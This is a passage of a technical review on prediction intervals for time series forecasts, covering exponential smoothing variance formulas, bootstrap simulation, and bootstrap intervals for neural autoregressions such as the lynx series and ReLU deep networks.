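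In *A note on simultaneous calibrated prediction intervals for time series*, Fonseca, Giummolè and Vidoni object that Wolf and Wunderli's method suits only large samples, where errors in the estimated parameters hardly matter. This seems too harsh, since Wolf and Wunderli re-estimate the model on every artificial history to account for those errors, and their coverage is already good with 100 observations. Fonseca and colleagues do test series with only 20 observations, though. They adjust the multiplier by a parametric bootstrap and get coverage closer to the nominal level than the plug-in limits do. The improvement is smaller for longer paths, and their examples all assume normal shocks.

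Wolf and Wunderli also forecast quarterly growth in United States output twelve quarters ahead, using moving windows of 120 quarters. Separate 90% intervals contained 64.3% of the 126 resulting paths, the Scheffé band 73.0%, neighbouring paths 88.1% and the new band 89.7%. The last two differ by only two paths. The windows overlap so much that the test contains only about eleven separate three-year periods, too few to rank the better methods. Growth also became less volatile after 1980, so bands estimated from earlier data may have been too wide for later years, which would raise the coverage of every method.

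## Exponential smoothing: from exact formulas to models that need simulation

A company that forecasts thousands of products every month rarely has outside inputs for each of them. Exponential smoothing needs only the series itself. It keeps a running estimate of the level of the series and, if necessary, of its trend and seasonal pattern, and it corrects these estimates after every observation. The simplest versions have an exact formula for the interval. Others have a formula for the variance only, and some have no formula for either.

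### The model behind simple smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing forecasts every future value with the current level, a weighted average of past observations. If the smoothing parameter α is 0.5, the latest observation has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.25, the next 0.125, and so on. The forecaster doesn't have to recompute this average each time, because adding α times the latest forecast error to the old level gives the same result.

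To get an interval as well, the forecaster uses the statistical model behind this rule:

y(t) = ℓ(t−1) + ε(t)

ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1) + α·ε(t)

Here ℓ(t) is the level after period t. Statisticians call this a state space model because one equation describes the observation and the other describes an unobserved state, the level. The same shock enters both equations, so a simulation draws only one number per step. According to OTexts, the level never changes if α is 0, and the series is a random walk if α is 1.

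Applying the equations repeatedly from the last observation gives

y(T+h) = ℓ(T) + α·[ε(T+1) + … + ε(T+h−1)] + ε(T+h)

The point forecast is ℓ(T), and the rest is the forecast error. The final shock contributes σ² to the variance, and each of the h − 1 shocks before it contributes α²σ². The total is

forecast error variance = σ² × [1 + α²(h − 1)]

With α = 0.5, σ = 10 and h = 4, the variance is 100 × 1.75 = 175, so the standard deviation is 13.2 and the 95% half-width is 25.9. The Box-Jenkins formula gives the same answer, since simple smoothing is equivalent to an ARIMA model with one difference and one moving-average term. *Forecasting with ETS models* lists this variance and those of five related models, but uses the symbol σ with subscript h for the variance and then multiplies it by 1.96 in the interval. The 1.96 should multiply the square root of the variance; multiplying the variance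 itself would give a half-width of 343 in this example.

Inventory systems often need the total demand over a delivery period. Snyder and Grose (1996), in *Business Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, complain that such systems typically treat demand in successive periods as independent, which contradicts the smoothing method that produced the forecasts. In the example, assuming independence would give the four-period total a standard deviation of 20. But the first shock also raises each of the next three values by half its size, so it enters the total 2.5 times, and the next three shocks enter 2, 1.5 and 1 times. The correct standard deviation is 36.7. A safety stock calculated from the lower figure to run out 2.5% of the time would run out about 14% of the time.

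### Trends, seasons and labels

Holt's linear method adds a trend, b(t), which the same shock also updates:

y(t) = ℓ(t−1) + b(t−1) + ε(t)

ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1) + b(t−1) + α·ε(t)

b(t) = b(t−1) + β·ε(t)

A shock now changes the slope as well as the level, so its effect grows with time. After j steps, the effect is α + βj times the shock. A damped trend multiplies the slope by a number φ below 1 at each step, so the effect levels off.

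A three-letter label describes each model by its error, trend and seasonal pattern, in that order. A stands for additive, M for multiplicative and N for none, and Ad is a damped additive trend. Simple smoothing with additive errors is ETS(A,N,N), and Holt's method is ETS(A,A,N). With α = 0.5, β = 0.1, φ = 0.9 and σ = 10, the 95% half-widths are:

| Model or rule | 1 step | 4 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
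| ETS(A,N,N), no trend | 19.6 | 25.9 | 38.0 |
| ETS(A,Ad,N), damped trend | 19.6 | 30.1 | 62.3 |
| ETS(A,A,N), linear trend | 19.6 | 30.9 | 76.9 |
| One-step width times √h | 19.6 | 39.2 | 67.9 |

The last row shows the random-walk rule, which Chatfield warns against using for other models. At twelve steps, its intervals are far too wide for simple smoothing and somewhat too narrow for the linear trend.

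An additive seasonal pattern adds to the interval's width only once a year. If γ is the fraction of each shock that goes into the seasonal pattern, a January shock changes the forecast for the following January by (α + γ) times its size, but changes the forecasts for the months in between by only α times its size. With monthly data, the extra variance therefore first appears at horizon 13.

### Three classes of model

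In a model with multiplicative errors, the shock is a proportion of the forecast. For simple smoothing, the equations of ETS(M,N,N) are

y(t) = ℓ(t−1) × (1 + ε(t))

ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1) × (1 + α·ε(t))

With the same α and starting level, this model gives the same point forecasts as ETS(A,N,N). In practice the two models seldom get the same α, because ETS(A,N,N) is usually fitted by minimizing squared errors and this model by minimizing squared relative errors. Akram, Hyndman and Ord (2008), in *Exponential smoothing and non-negative data*, fitted both to 28 years of United States freight car shipments and got an α of 0.32 with additive errors and 0.01 with multiplicative errors.

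Combining the error types with the possible trends and seasonal patterns gives thirty models. Koehler, Hyndman and colleagues (2005), in *Prediction intervals for exponential smoothing using two new classes of state space models*, divide the tractable ones into three classes. An earlier version, *Prediction Intervals for Exponential Smoothing State Space Models* (2001), gives variance formulas for fifteen models:

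| Class | Errors | Seasonal pattern | Models | Forecast error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | additive | none or additive | 6 | exact, and the same at any level |
| 2 | multiplicative | none or additive | 6 | exact, and larger at higher levels |
| 3 | multiplicative | multiplicative | 3 | exact but long, so approximations are common |

Models in all three classes can have no trend, a linear trend or a damped trend. If the shocks are normal, the forecast error in the first class is also normal, and its variance is enough to calculate the interval's width. Models in the other two classes multiply shocks together, so the forecast error is not normal beyond the first step, and even an exact variance gives only an approximate interval. Software packages handle this differently. Oracle's program, according to its documentation, uses an approximate correction for the second class and simulation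 for the third.

For ETS(M,N,N), the formula in Akram and colleagues' paper reduces to

forecast error variance = ℓ(T)² × [(1 + σ²)(1 + α²σ²)^(h−1) − 1]

if the relative shocks average zero and have variance σ². Suppose that a series has spent most of its history around 100, where an error of 10 units and an error of 10% are the same thing. With α = 0.5, the four-step 95% half-widths depend on where the series is now:

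| Current level | Additive errors | Multiplicative errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.9 | 13.0 |
| 100 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 200 | 25.9 | 52.0 |

The point forecasts in each row are equal, so comparing their accuracy doesn't help the forecaster choose a column. A plot of the residuals against the level is more helpful. With a multiplicative seasonal pattern, the interval width also changes over the year. If December is normally 50% above the level and February 20% below it, a shock with a standard deviation of 10% gives one-step half-widths of 29.4 and 15.7 at a level of 100.

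### Three paths with relative shocks

To simulate ETS(M,N,N), the forecaster divides each past error by its forecast and resamples these relative residuals. In this example, a series has risen to 200, α = 0.5, and the relative residuals are ±0.05, ±0.10, ±0.15 and ±0.20. The last column shows an additive model that treats the same errors as ±5, ±10, ±15 and ±20 units, as if most of them had occurred when the level was around 100.

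| Path | Relative shocks | Multiplicative errors | Additive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, −0.05, 0.20 | 220.0, 199.5, 245.7 | 210.0, 200.0, 222.5 |
| B | −0.15, −0.10, 0.05 | 170.0, 166.5, 184.5 | 185.0, 182.5, 192.5 |
| C | 0.05, 0.15, −0.20 | 210.0, 235.8, 176.3 | 205.0, 217.5, 190.0 |

On path A, the first value is 200 × 1.10 = 220. The level rises by half that percentage, to 200 × 1.05 = 210. The second value is 210 × 0.95 = 199.5, and the level falls to 210 × 0.975 = 204.75. The third value is 204.75 × 1.20 = 245.7. By the third step, the multiplicative paths span 69 units and the additive paths span 32.5.

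Resampling also keeps the paths above zero in most cases. If past sales were positive and so were their forecasts, no relative residual can be as low as −1, so no simulated value can be negative. Normal shocks give no such protection. Akram and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for a volatile series with a level of 100, an α of 0.8 and a relative shock variance of 0.1:

| Model | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
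|---|---|---|---|
| Additive errors, normal | 38 to 162 | −17 to 217 | −61 to 261 |
| Multiplicative errors, normal | 38 to 162 | −25 to 225 | −88 to 288 |
| Simple smoothing of the logarithm | 52 to 175 | 26 to 256 | 14 to 326 |

The first two rows are useless for sales ten steps ahead. The same table has another lognormal row, for ETS(M,N,N) itself, with limits of 15 and 657 at ten steps. These limits come from using the variance of relative sales as if it were the variance of their logarithm. The paper's formulas give about 15 to 352 instead. *Staying Positive* (Svetunkov and Boylan, 2024) proposes lognormal, gamma or inverse Gaussian shocks for models of this kind, all of which rule out negative values.

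### When the average path leaves the point forecast

The usual point forecast sets all future shocks to zero. In ETS(M,N,N), it equals the mean of the simulated paths if the relative shocks average zero, because each shock multiplies the level by an independent factor that averages 1. The median is lower. With α = 0.5 and normal shocks with a standard deviation of 10%, it is about 1.6% below the point forecast at twelve steps. These results contradict *Forecasting with ETS models*, which describes the point forecasts as medians and says that they differ from the means when errors are multiplicative.

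Centring the residuals matters more here than in an additive model. If the relative residuals average 1% and the forecaster doesn't subtract this average, the mean of the paths twelve steps ahead will be 6.7% above the point forecast.

With a multiplicative trend, the average path differs from the path without shocks even when the shocks are centred on zero. In ETS(M,M,N), the trend is a growth factor that multiplies the level, and a positive shock raises both. It therefore raises later values by more than an equal negative shock lowers them, so the average path is higher. With α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and shocks of 10%, the gap is 0.05% at two steps and about 5.6% at twelve.

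For eleven of the thirty models, the mean of the simulated paths is undefined beyond a certain horizon. Most of these models combine additive errors with a multiplicative trend or seasonal pattern, and their equations divide each shock by the current level or a seasonal factor. If the shocks are normal, the divisor can fall close to zero, however rarely, and make the next growth or seasonal factor enormous. Akram and colleagues show that the variance is infinite and the mean undefined from three steps ahead, or from just over a year ahead if only the seasonal pattern is multiplicative. The quantiles still exist, so simulated intervals converge as the number of paths grows, but the simulated mean does not. If the series is far above zero, the problem may not appear in 5,000 paths.

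Akram and colleagues prove that in very long simulations of ETS(M,N,N), nearly every path eventually approaches zero, although the mean stays constant because of a few enormous paths. For example, suppose that the level rises or falls by 50% at each step with equal chance. After two steps, a level of 100 has become 225, 75, 75 or 25. The mean is still 100, but three of the four values are below it. With α = 0.3 and shocks of 30%, a typical path loses only about 0.4% per step. This hardly affects a twelve-month forecast, but after 2,000 steps a typical path would be close to zero.

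### The 1996 experiment

The formulas and the hand simulation above treat α and the starting level as known, but both are estimates. Snyder and Grose tested three ways of allowing for this.

The first is a formula based on the Hessian, which measures how sharply the sum of squared errors rises as the estimates move away from their best values. A flat minimum means the estimates are imprecise. The method adds variance to the forecast to account for this, then uses normal quantiles. The other two methods are bootstraps that refit the model and collect predictive roots, which are the simulated future values minus their forecasts. One draws the shocks from the residuals, and the other draws them from a normal distribution with the same variance.

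The experiment used simple smoothing and Holt's linear trend, each with low, intermediate and high smoothing parameters. The shocks had standard deviations of 5 or 10 and came from either a normal distribution or a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. Each simulation generated 1,000 series, and each bootstrap had 1,000 repetitions. Snyder and Grose report coverage as a percentage of the nominal level, so 100 is ideal, and a 95% interval with a score of 98 contains the actual value 93.1% of the time.

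| Setting | Residual bootstrap | Hessian formula | Parametric bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple smoothing** | | | |
| Normal shocks | 97.6 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| t shocks | 97.1 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| 30 observations | 96.4 | 97.8 | 99.0 |
| 200 observations | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| **Linear trend** | | | |
| Normal shocks | 95.8 | 96.1 | 98.2 |
| t shocks | 96.4 | 97.2 | 98.7 |
| 20 observations | 84.5 | 85.7 | 90.7 |
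| 30 observations | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.6 |
| 50 observations | 96.4 | 96.8 | 98.6 |
| One step ahead | 97.9 | 98.0 | 99.8 |
| Five steps ahead | 94.3 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

All three methods gave intervals that were too narrow on average. The parametric bootstrap came closest, and the residual bootstrap was worse than the formula, even with t shocks. For the linear trend with 20 observations, the scores correspond to about 80%, 81% and 86% coverage for a 95% interval. The other averages appear to leave out the samples of 20, and including them would lower those averages.

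Part of the common shortfall arises because Snyder and Grose do not correct for shrunken residuals. The trend model estimates two starting values and two smoothing parameters. Fitting these four values to 20 observations makes the residual variance roughly 20% too low.

The t shocks were a much easier test for the normal methods than their heavy tails suggest. A t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, has 95% limits of ±1.99, against ±1.96 for the normal. With known parameters, a normal one-step interval would cover 94.8% of such shocks at the 95% level and 91.3% at the 90% level. The residual bootstrap therefore had almost nothing to correct, but it still had to estimate the tails from a small sample. The normal methods would have faced a harder test with exponential shocks, or at the 99% level, where the limits are ±3.12 for the t-distribution and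 ±2.58 for the normal.

It is less clear why the two bootstraps differ so much. They take their variance from the same residuals, so shrunken residuals should hurt both. The ceiling on resampled shocks doesn't easily explain the difference, because it should matter less at longer horizons, and for the linear trend the gap in the scores grows from 1.9 at one step to 2.9 at five. Snyder and Grose offer no explanation, but they didn't centre the residuals, which may have contributed. If the residuals' mean is not zero, their spread is smaller than the normal version assumes.

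Residuals look more useful with longer real series. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues forecast 14,407 monthly series of 324 observations each, up to twelve months ahead, in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026). They kept the standard deviations from the exponential smoothing formulas but replaced the normal quantiles with rescaled quantiles of the residuals. This improved the continuous ranked probability score, a measure of the whole forecast distribution's accuracy, by 3.25%.

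The gain probably has little to do with skewness, because a version that forces the distribution to be symmetric gained 3.14%. Genuine forecast errors did not work better than residuals. They gained only 1.76%, and collecting them meant refitting the model at every past month, which took 83 seconds per series instead of 0.45.

This method gives the forecast error the same shape at every horizon, without simulation. For simple smoothing, this is often a fair approximation when α is small. At twelve steps, the final shock accounts for 90% of the variance if α is 0.1, but only 27% if α is 0.5, in which case simulation would give a noticeably different shape.

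Gardner's review *Exponential smoothing* predicts that the analytic intervals for these models will almost certainly be too narrow because they assume normal shocks. The intervals are plausibly too narrow, but the normality assumption is a doubtful explanation because it can also make them too wide, as it did with exponential shocks. Errors in the estimated parameters and a wrongly chosen model are more likely causes.

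### Converting a forecast back from logarithms

Snyder and Grose also forecast Malaysia's gross national product per person from annual data ending in 1994. The series grew roughly exponentially, so they took logarithms, fitted a linear trend by exponential smoothing, and ran the parametric bootstrap on the logarithms. For 1999 they forecast $5,390, with a 90% interval from about $5,000 to $5,750 (7.3% below the forecast to 6.7% above it).

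The limits remain valid after the conversion because the exponential function keeps values in the same order. If 5% of the simulated logarithms are below some limit, 5% of the simulated incomes are below the exponential of that limit. Converting the mean of the logarithms, however, does not generally give the mean income. If two equally likely simulated incomes are $100 and $400, averaging their logarithms and converting back gives $200, but the mean income is $250. So the forecaster should convert every simulated value before averaging.

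If the errors in the logarithm are normal, the converted point forecast is the median, and the mean is e^(s²/2) times the median, where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm's forecast error. The Malaysian limits imply an s of about 0.043 in 1999, which puts the mean about $5 above the median. With s = 0.5, the mean would be 13% above the median. Hyndman notes in *Forecasting using ETS models* that R's forecast function returns the median after such a transformation unless the user asks for the mean.

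The correction should be applied only to the point forecast. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2005), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for power-transformed time series*, describe an earlier proposal to apply it also to the ends of the interval. With s = 0.5, this would shift a correct 95% interval upwards, so that 4.4% of outcomes fell below it and 1.4% above. The paper instead applies the authors' 2004 bootstrap to the transformed series and converts each simulated future value back to the original scale before taking quantiles.

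The conversion is sound, but the Malaysian intervals look much too narrow, even though Snyder and Grose call the results plausible. For 1995 the limits are 4.3% below and 3.7% above the forecast. In the published data, a forecast that repeated the previous year's growth rate would have missed by more than 4.3% in 12 of 27 years. A fitted smoothing model might do better, but hardly well enough to justify a 90% interval that narrow.

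### Bagging and interval simulation

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, also resamples residual-like quantities and fits exponential smoothing models, but its purpose is a better point forecast. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Benítez (2016), in *Bagging exponential smoothing methods using STL decomposition and Box–Cox transformation*, use the following steps:

1. Transform the series, for example by taking logarithms, so that its fluctuations are about the same size throughout.
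2. Split it into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, using a smoothing procedure called STL.
3. Build a new remainder from randomly chosen blocks of consecutive values.
4. Add the trend and seasonal pattern back, and reverse the transformation. The result is an alternative history.
5. Fit an exponential smoothing model to each alternative history, and average the point forecasts.

Bergmeir and colleagues report significantly better forecasts. The gain on a single series can be negligible, as it is for Australian tourist arrivals in *Forecasting with ETS models*, which averages 100 alternative histories. *Exploring the sources of uncertainty*, by Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir, examines why the method works.

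The spread of the 100 forecasts would be much too narrow as a prediction interval. If the forecasts for next month have a standard deviation of 3 and the shocks have a standard deviation of 10, a range of ±1.96 × 3 = ±5.9 around the average forecast would contain the actual value about 43% of the time. The correct half-width for 95% coverage is about 1.96 × √(9 + 100) = 20.5, provided the spread of the forecasts is a fair measure of estimation error.

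To get such an interval by simulation, the forecaster can combine the two methods:

1. Create an alternative history and choose and fit a model on it.
2. Run that model, with its new parameters, through the real series to find the current level, trend and seasonal pattern.
3. Simulate one future path from there, drawing shocks from the residuals.
4. Repeat, and take quantiles across all the paths.

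The interval then allows for uncertainty in the parameters and the choice of model, as well as future shocks. The second step matters because an alternative history ends at values that never occurred, so its final level is partly random. If the remainder is independent noise with the same standard deviation as the shocks, and α is 0.5, starting from that level would make the one-step interval about 15% too wide.

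## Neural autoregression: the lynx series and a 2026 test of deep networks

A neural autoregression feeds the last few values of the series into a neural network, a flexible function with many adjustable numbers called weights, which outputs the one-step forecast. Unlike exponential smoothing, which builds the forecast from a level and perhaps a trend and a seasonal pattern, it does not fix the form of the forecast in advance. The model is still y(t) = f(past values) + ε(t), so a forecaster can simulate it like any other. Some networks output a whole distribution for the next value, but this kind outputs a single number, so the shocks have to come from the residuals or from a distribution fitted to them. Relying on the residuals is risky because a function flexible enough to fit any pattern can also fit noise.

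### A network for the lynx series

The simplest networks have one layer of hidden units between the inputs and the output. Each hidden unit multiplies the lagged values by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' results plus another constant. If the curve were a straight line, the network would reduce to a linear autoregression.

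One popular curve is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with one lag and two such units might compute

f(y) = 1 + 0.8·max(0, y) − 1.2·max(0, y − 2)

For positive values, this forecast rises as the last value increases to 2 and then falls, as it might for a population that outgrows its food supply. It is 1.8 after a value of either 1 or 4. A linear autoregression with one lag cannot produce a forecast that rises and then falls as the last value increases.

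Training adjusts the weights to make the squared one-step errors small. It usually starts from random weights, and different starting points lead to different networks that fit about equally well.

Hyndman (2017), in *Prediction intervals for NNETAR models*, fitted a network to the annual number of lynx trapped in Canada from 1821 to 1934, which rises and falls about every ten years. The network takes eight lags as inputs and has four hidden units. Each hidden unit has eight weights and a constant, and the output has four weights and a constant, which makes 41 numbers to estimate. The software trains 20 such networks from different starting weights and averages their outputs, so that f depends less on any one set of starting weights.

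Hyndman also transformed the counts to 2(√y − 1), so that the shocks would be roughly the same size at high and low counts. The estimated variance of the shocks is 98.1 on this scale, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 for √y. If the shocks are normal, a one-step forecast of 1,000 lynx has a 95% interval from about 480 to 1,710. For a forecast of 4,000, the interval is twice as wide, from about 2,870 to 5,320.

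To simulate a path, the program keeps a list of the last eight values. It computes f from the list, adds a shock, puts the result at the front of the list and drops the oldest value. From the ninth step on, f uses only simulated values. Hyndman first plots nine paths of 20 years each, then computes intervals for the same 20 years from 1,000 paths with normal shocks.

Every path uses the same averaged network, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 41 weights. The differences between the 20 networks would be a poor measure of this uncertainty, because all 20 were trained on the same data and differ only because of their starting weights. A different sample of lynx counts would have changed all of them.

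### Averaging paths and iterating the forecast

Iterating the network with every shock set to zero generally gives a different point forecast from averaging the simulated paths. Suppose the last value in the small network above is 4, and the next shock is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Iterating gives f(4) = 1.8 and then f(1.8) = 2.44. With the shock, the next value is 2.8 or 0.8, and the forecasts for the following step are 2.28 and 1.64, which average 1.96. The iterated forecast is too high because 1.8 is close to the peak of f at 2, and a shock in either direction moves the series away from the peak.

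A function that bends upwards has the opposite effect. Suppose the next value is standard normal, and the network computes max(0, y). Iterating feeds in the average next value, 0, and gives a forecast of 0 for the step after. The true mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, because the network replaces negative values with 0 but leaves positive ones unchanged. If another standard normal shock arrives at the second step, a forecast of 0 has an expected squared error of 1.50, compared with 1.34 for a forecast of 0.40. The correct 95% interval runs from −1.77 to 2.80, so an interval centred on the iterated forecast would be too low.

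Wu and Politis, in *Bootstrap prediction inference of nonlinear autoregressive models*, measured the cost of iterating in a model with a known nonlinear form:

y(t) = 0.2 + ln(0.5 + |y(t−1)|) + ε(t)

The shocks are standard normal. In 5,000 simulated series of 400 observations, the mean squared errors were:

| Forecast | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of paths, true model | 0.960 | 1.236 | 1.210 | 1.215 |
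| Average of paths, estimated model | 0.964 | 1.239 | 1.214 | 1.218 |
| Iterated, true model | 0.960 | 1.375 | 1.489 | 1.631 |
| Iterated, estimated model | 0.964 | 1.383 | 1.491 | 1.608 |

At five steps, iterating the estimated model raises the squared error by 32%, while estimating the coefficients adds almost no error. The iterated forecast is still inaccurate when the true model is known, because the model uses the absolute value of the series. When the series is near zero, a large shock in either direction makes |y| larger and so raises the following value. Without shocks, the model's forecast falls and stays below 0.2, although the series averages about 0.4.

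For a cyclical series like the lynx counts, a forecast made without shocks can look very different from the average of the simulated paths. Without shocks, a network may repeat the cycle almost unchanged for 20 years. In the simulated paths, shocks bring some peaks forward and delay others, so the average path flattens out. If the timing of a ten-year cycle has a standard deviation of two years by the end of the forecast, averaging shrinks a smooth wave to about 45% of its height. The flatter forecast has the smaller expected squared error, although it doesn't resemble any of the likely futures.

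R's forecast package iterates the network to get the point forecast, even if the user asks for simulated intervals, while the newer fable package reports the mean of the simulated values. According to fable's documentation, if the user turns simulation off, the package cannot estimate any uncertainty for the network and returns a distribution with all its probability on one value.

### Residuals that are too small

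A network with enough hidden units can closely fit every training observation. This shrinks its residuals and its forecast intervals, even though its forecasts of new data get worse. This is why the forecast package's manual warns about overfitted networks.

A linear regression with 41 coefficients gives a rough idea of how much overfitting could narrow the intervals. With eight lags, the 114 lynx counts leave 106 observations to fit. The regression's average residual variance would be σ²(1 − 41/106), or 0.61σ². For new data with similar lagged values, the variance of the forecast error would be about σ²(1 + 41/106), or 1.39σ². A 95% interval based on the residuals would be a third too narrow and cover about 81% of outcomes. The lynx network isn't a linear regression, and averaging 20 networks probably reduces the overfitting, so its intervals could be closer to the right width and coverage.

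The remedy in the package's documentation is to base the shocks on cross-validation errors:

1. Divide the observations into groups, for example ten.
2. Train the network on nine groups and forecast each observation in the tenth from its actual lagged values.
3. Do the same for every other group, and collect the errors.
4. Train the network on all the data and simulate paths from it, with shocks based on the collected errors.

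The documentation shows this for monthly accidental deaths in the United States, using a network with two hidden units. The example is a parametric simulation that draws normal shocks with the same standard deviation as the cross-validation errors. Resampling the errors would also preserve their skewness and heavy tails. The example uses only 100 paths, which gives each 95% limit a standard error of about 14%, so anyone copying the code would benefit from using more.

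Other methods get out-of-sample errors in different ways. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) uses cross-validation errors in a bootstrap for regression, on the grounds that ordinary residuals often underestimate the prediction error. EnbPI, one of the methods compared in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026), trains 30 models on different bootstrap samples. It computes the error for each observation from the average prediction of the models trained without that observation. With ordinary resampling of individual observations, a sample omits any given observation about 37% of the time, so about 11 of the 30 models would be available for each error. This adds little computation for anyone who already averages several networks. EnbPI then adds and subtracts a quantile of the absolute errors from the forecast, so its intervals are symmetric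 and it produces no paths.

A simpler option is to set aside part of the data, which leaves the network fewer training examples. As described in *pintervals* (2026), this approach also requires that the held-out data represent the process being forecast and that the errors be roughly independent with a common distribution. Cross-validation errors must meet much the same conditions before a forecaster can use them as shocks.

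### When only the coefficients are unknown

Wu and Politis tested seven nonlinear models of known form, which separates estimation error from the problem of finding the right function. They used 5,000 series for each setting and compared residuals from the fitted model with leave-one-out residuals. They also compared plain simulation with a version that refits the model on artificial histories and uses predictive roots.

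The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for three of the models with 50 observations. Average widths are in brackets. The logarithmic model is the one above. The threshold model has separate linear equations for positive and negative last values. The exponential model is y(t) = ln(10 + 5e^(0.9y(t−1))) + ε(t).

| Model and horizon | Plain, fitted residuals | Plain, leave-one-out | Refitted, fitted residuals | Refitted, leave-one-out | True model known |
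|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 1 step | 92.8% (3.75) | 93.9% (3.92) | 94.0% (3.89) | 95.0% (4.06) | 95.3% (3.90) |
| Logarithmic, 5 steps | 93.1% (4.27) | 94.3% (4.43) | 93.5% (4.33) | 94.4% (4.49) | 94.3% (4.34) |
| Threshold, 1 step | 89.8% (3.66) | 92.6% (4.05) | 93.4% (4.22) | 95.2% (4.60) | 94.9% (3.90) |
| Threshold, 5 steps | 89.3% (5.38) | 92.1% (5.99) | 91.5% (8.97) | 93.8% (9.03) | 94.6% (5.65) |
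| Exponential, 1 step | 90.6% (3.72) | 92.0% (3.93) | 92.8% (4.04) | 94.1% (4.27) | 95.1% (3.90) |
| Exponential, 5 steps | 85.3% (6.34) | 87.2% (6.71) | 88.6% (7.36) | 90.4% (7.72) | 94.7% (7.23) |

The last column uses the true model and shock distribution, and its coverage is about 95% in every row. Simulation itself therefore works, and any shortfall in the other columns comes from estimation. Leave-one-out residuals improve coverage in every row, and combining them with refitting gives the highest coverage. Wu and Politis recommend this combination because forecasters can't tell whether their series is long enough for the plain interval.

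For the threshold model, following the recommendation makes the intervals much wider. At five steps, refitting with fitted residuals gives slightly lower coverage than leave-one-out residuals without refitting, yet the intervals are 50% wider. With only 50 observations, each of the two equations is fitted to few data points, and some refitted versions are close to unstable, so their paths spread very widely. A few huge intervals probably account for much of the average width. Wu and Politis reran the simulation when a forecast was abnormally large or small, so the published figures leave out the worst cases.

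Wu and Politis also forecast two real series from moving windows of 50 observations. The first is monthly changes in US deaths from pneumonia and influenza. Two months ahead, 95% intervals from a standard package for threshold models covered 68 of 77 outcomes. The refitted intervals covered 71, or 74 with leave-one-out residuals. At this horizon they were 58% wider than the package's intervals, or 116% wider with leave-one-out residuals, though Wu and Politis call them slightly longer. Covering three to six more outcomes out of 77 is weak evidence that the extra width is worthwhile.

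The second series is the quarterly US unemployment rate with its trend removed. A naive interval, which adds normal one-step limits to the iterated forecast, had nearly the same width at every horizon. Its coverage fell from 95.7% two quarters ahead to 88.6% five quarters ahead. At five quarters, the refitted interval was 25% wider than the naive one and had 95.7% coverage. The extra width is easier to justify for this series because uncertainty grows with the horizon.

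### A refitted interval for deep networks

A deep network has several hidden layers, each taking the previous layer's results as its inputs. *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, 2026) applies the same two kinds of interval to such networks.

The plain interval comes from a residual bootstrap with fixed parameters and 5,000 simulated paths. The refitted interval adds 1,000 repetitions, each with an artificial history, a newly trained network and a predictive root.

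The new network's forecast for each root must also be an average of simulated paths. The 2023 version of Wu and Politis's paper, *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, explains that the effect of future shocks does not cancel out in a nonlinear model, even if their mean is zero. Iterating the new network without simulated shocks would therefore put the interval in the wrong place. Averaging paths for each root nests one simulation inside another. With 1,000 test series, one combination of model and series length needs about a million trained networks.

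Wu proves that the plain interval's coverage converges to the nominal level as the series grows, under these main conditions:

- The true function is smooth, and the series is stationary, with a dependence on the past that fades exponentially.
- Extreme values are rare enough for a slowly widening range to contain all the observations.
- The network grows with the series, but more slowly, so that there are always more observations than weights.
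- Training comes close to the smallest squared error that a network of that size can achieve.
- The fitted function does not become too steep.

Another condition, which is harder to accept, is that the density of the lagged values must stay above some positive constant throughout their range. Wu's experiments violate it because they use normal shocks, which make the density fall towards zero in the tails. Wu also mentions a weaker, local version, which would only have to hold around the values from which the forecast starts.

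Convergence can also be very slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best bound Wu proves on the network's error shrinks as n^(−r/(2(r+d))), where n is the number of observations, r measures the smoothness of the true function and d is the number of lags. With r = 2, that is n^(−1/3) for one lag and n^(−1/12) for ten, so halving the bound takes 8 times as many observations with one lag and 4,096 times as many with ten. A network may do better than the bound, but the bound guarantees little for ten lags and a few hundred observations.

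The proof for the plain interval relies on stated conditions about the series and the network. The advantage of the refitted interval also depends on the assumption that the network's estimation error, suitably scaled, approaches a fixed distribution as the series grows. Wu knows of no proof of this for networks trained on dependent data. Under this assumption, Wu argues, networks trained on the artificial histories have errors with the same limiting distribution, because those histories reproduce the long-run behaviour of the series.

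### Coverage on simulated series

Wu tested three models with standard normal shocks:

- one lag: y(t) = ln(y(t−1)² + 1) + ε(t)
- five lags: y(t) = sin(sum of the last 5 values) + ε(t)
- ten lags: y(t) = sin(sum of the last 10 values) + ε(t)

Each setting has 1,000 series, so a coverage near 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Wu doesn't state the nominal level, but one-step widths close to 3.92 indicate 95%. The one-step results for the deep networks were:

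| Lags | Observations | Plain: coverage (width) | Refitted: coverage (width) | Residual variance implied by the plain width | Mean squared forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 92.7% (4.11) | 94.1% (4.28) | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 200 | 93.5% (3.84) | 93.2% (3.88) | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 500 | 95.0% (3.88) | 95.3% (3.88) | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 50 | 90.7% (4.42) | 92.0% (4.63) | 1.27 | 1.64 |
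| 5 | 200 | 87.7% (4.05) | 89.5% (4.36) | 1.07 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 500 | 88.0% (3.75) | 91.0% (4.18) | 0.91 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 50 | 89.7% (4.34) | 91.8% (4.60) | 1.23 | 1.64 |
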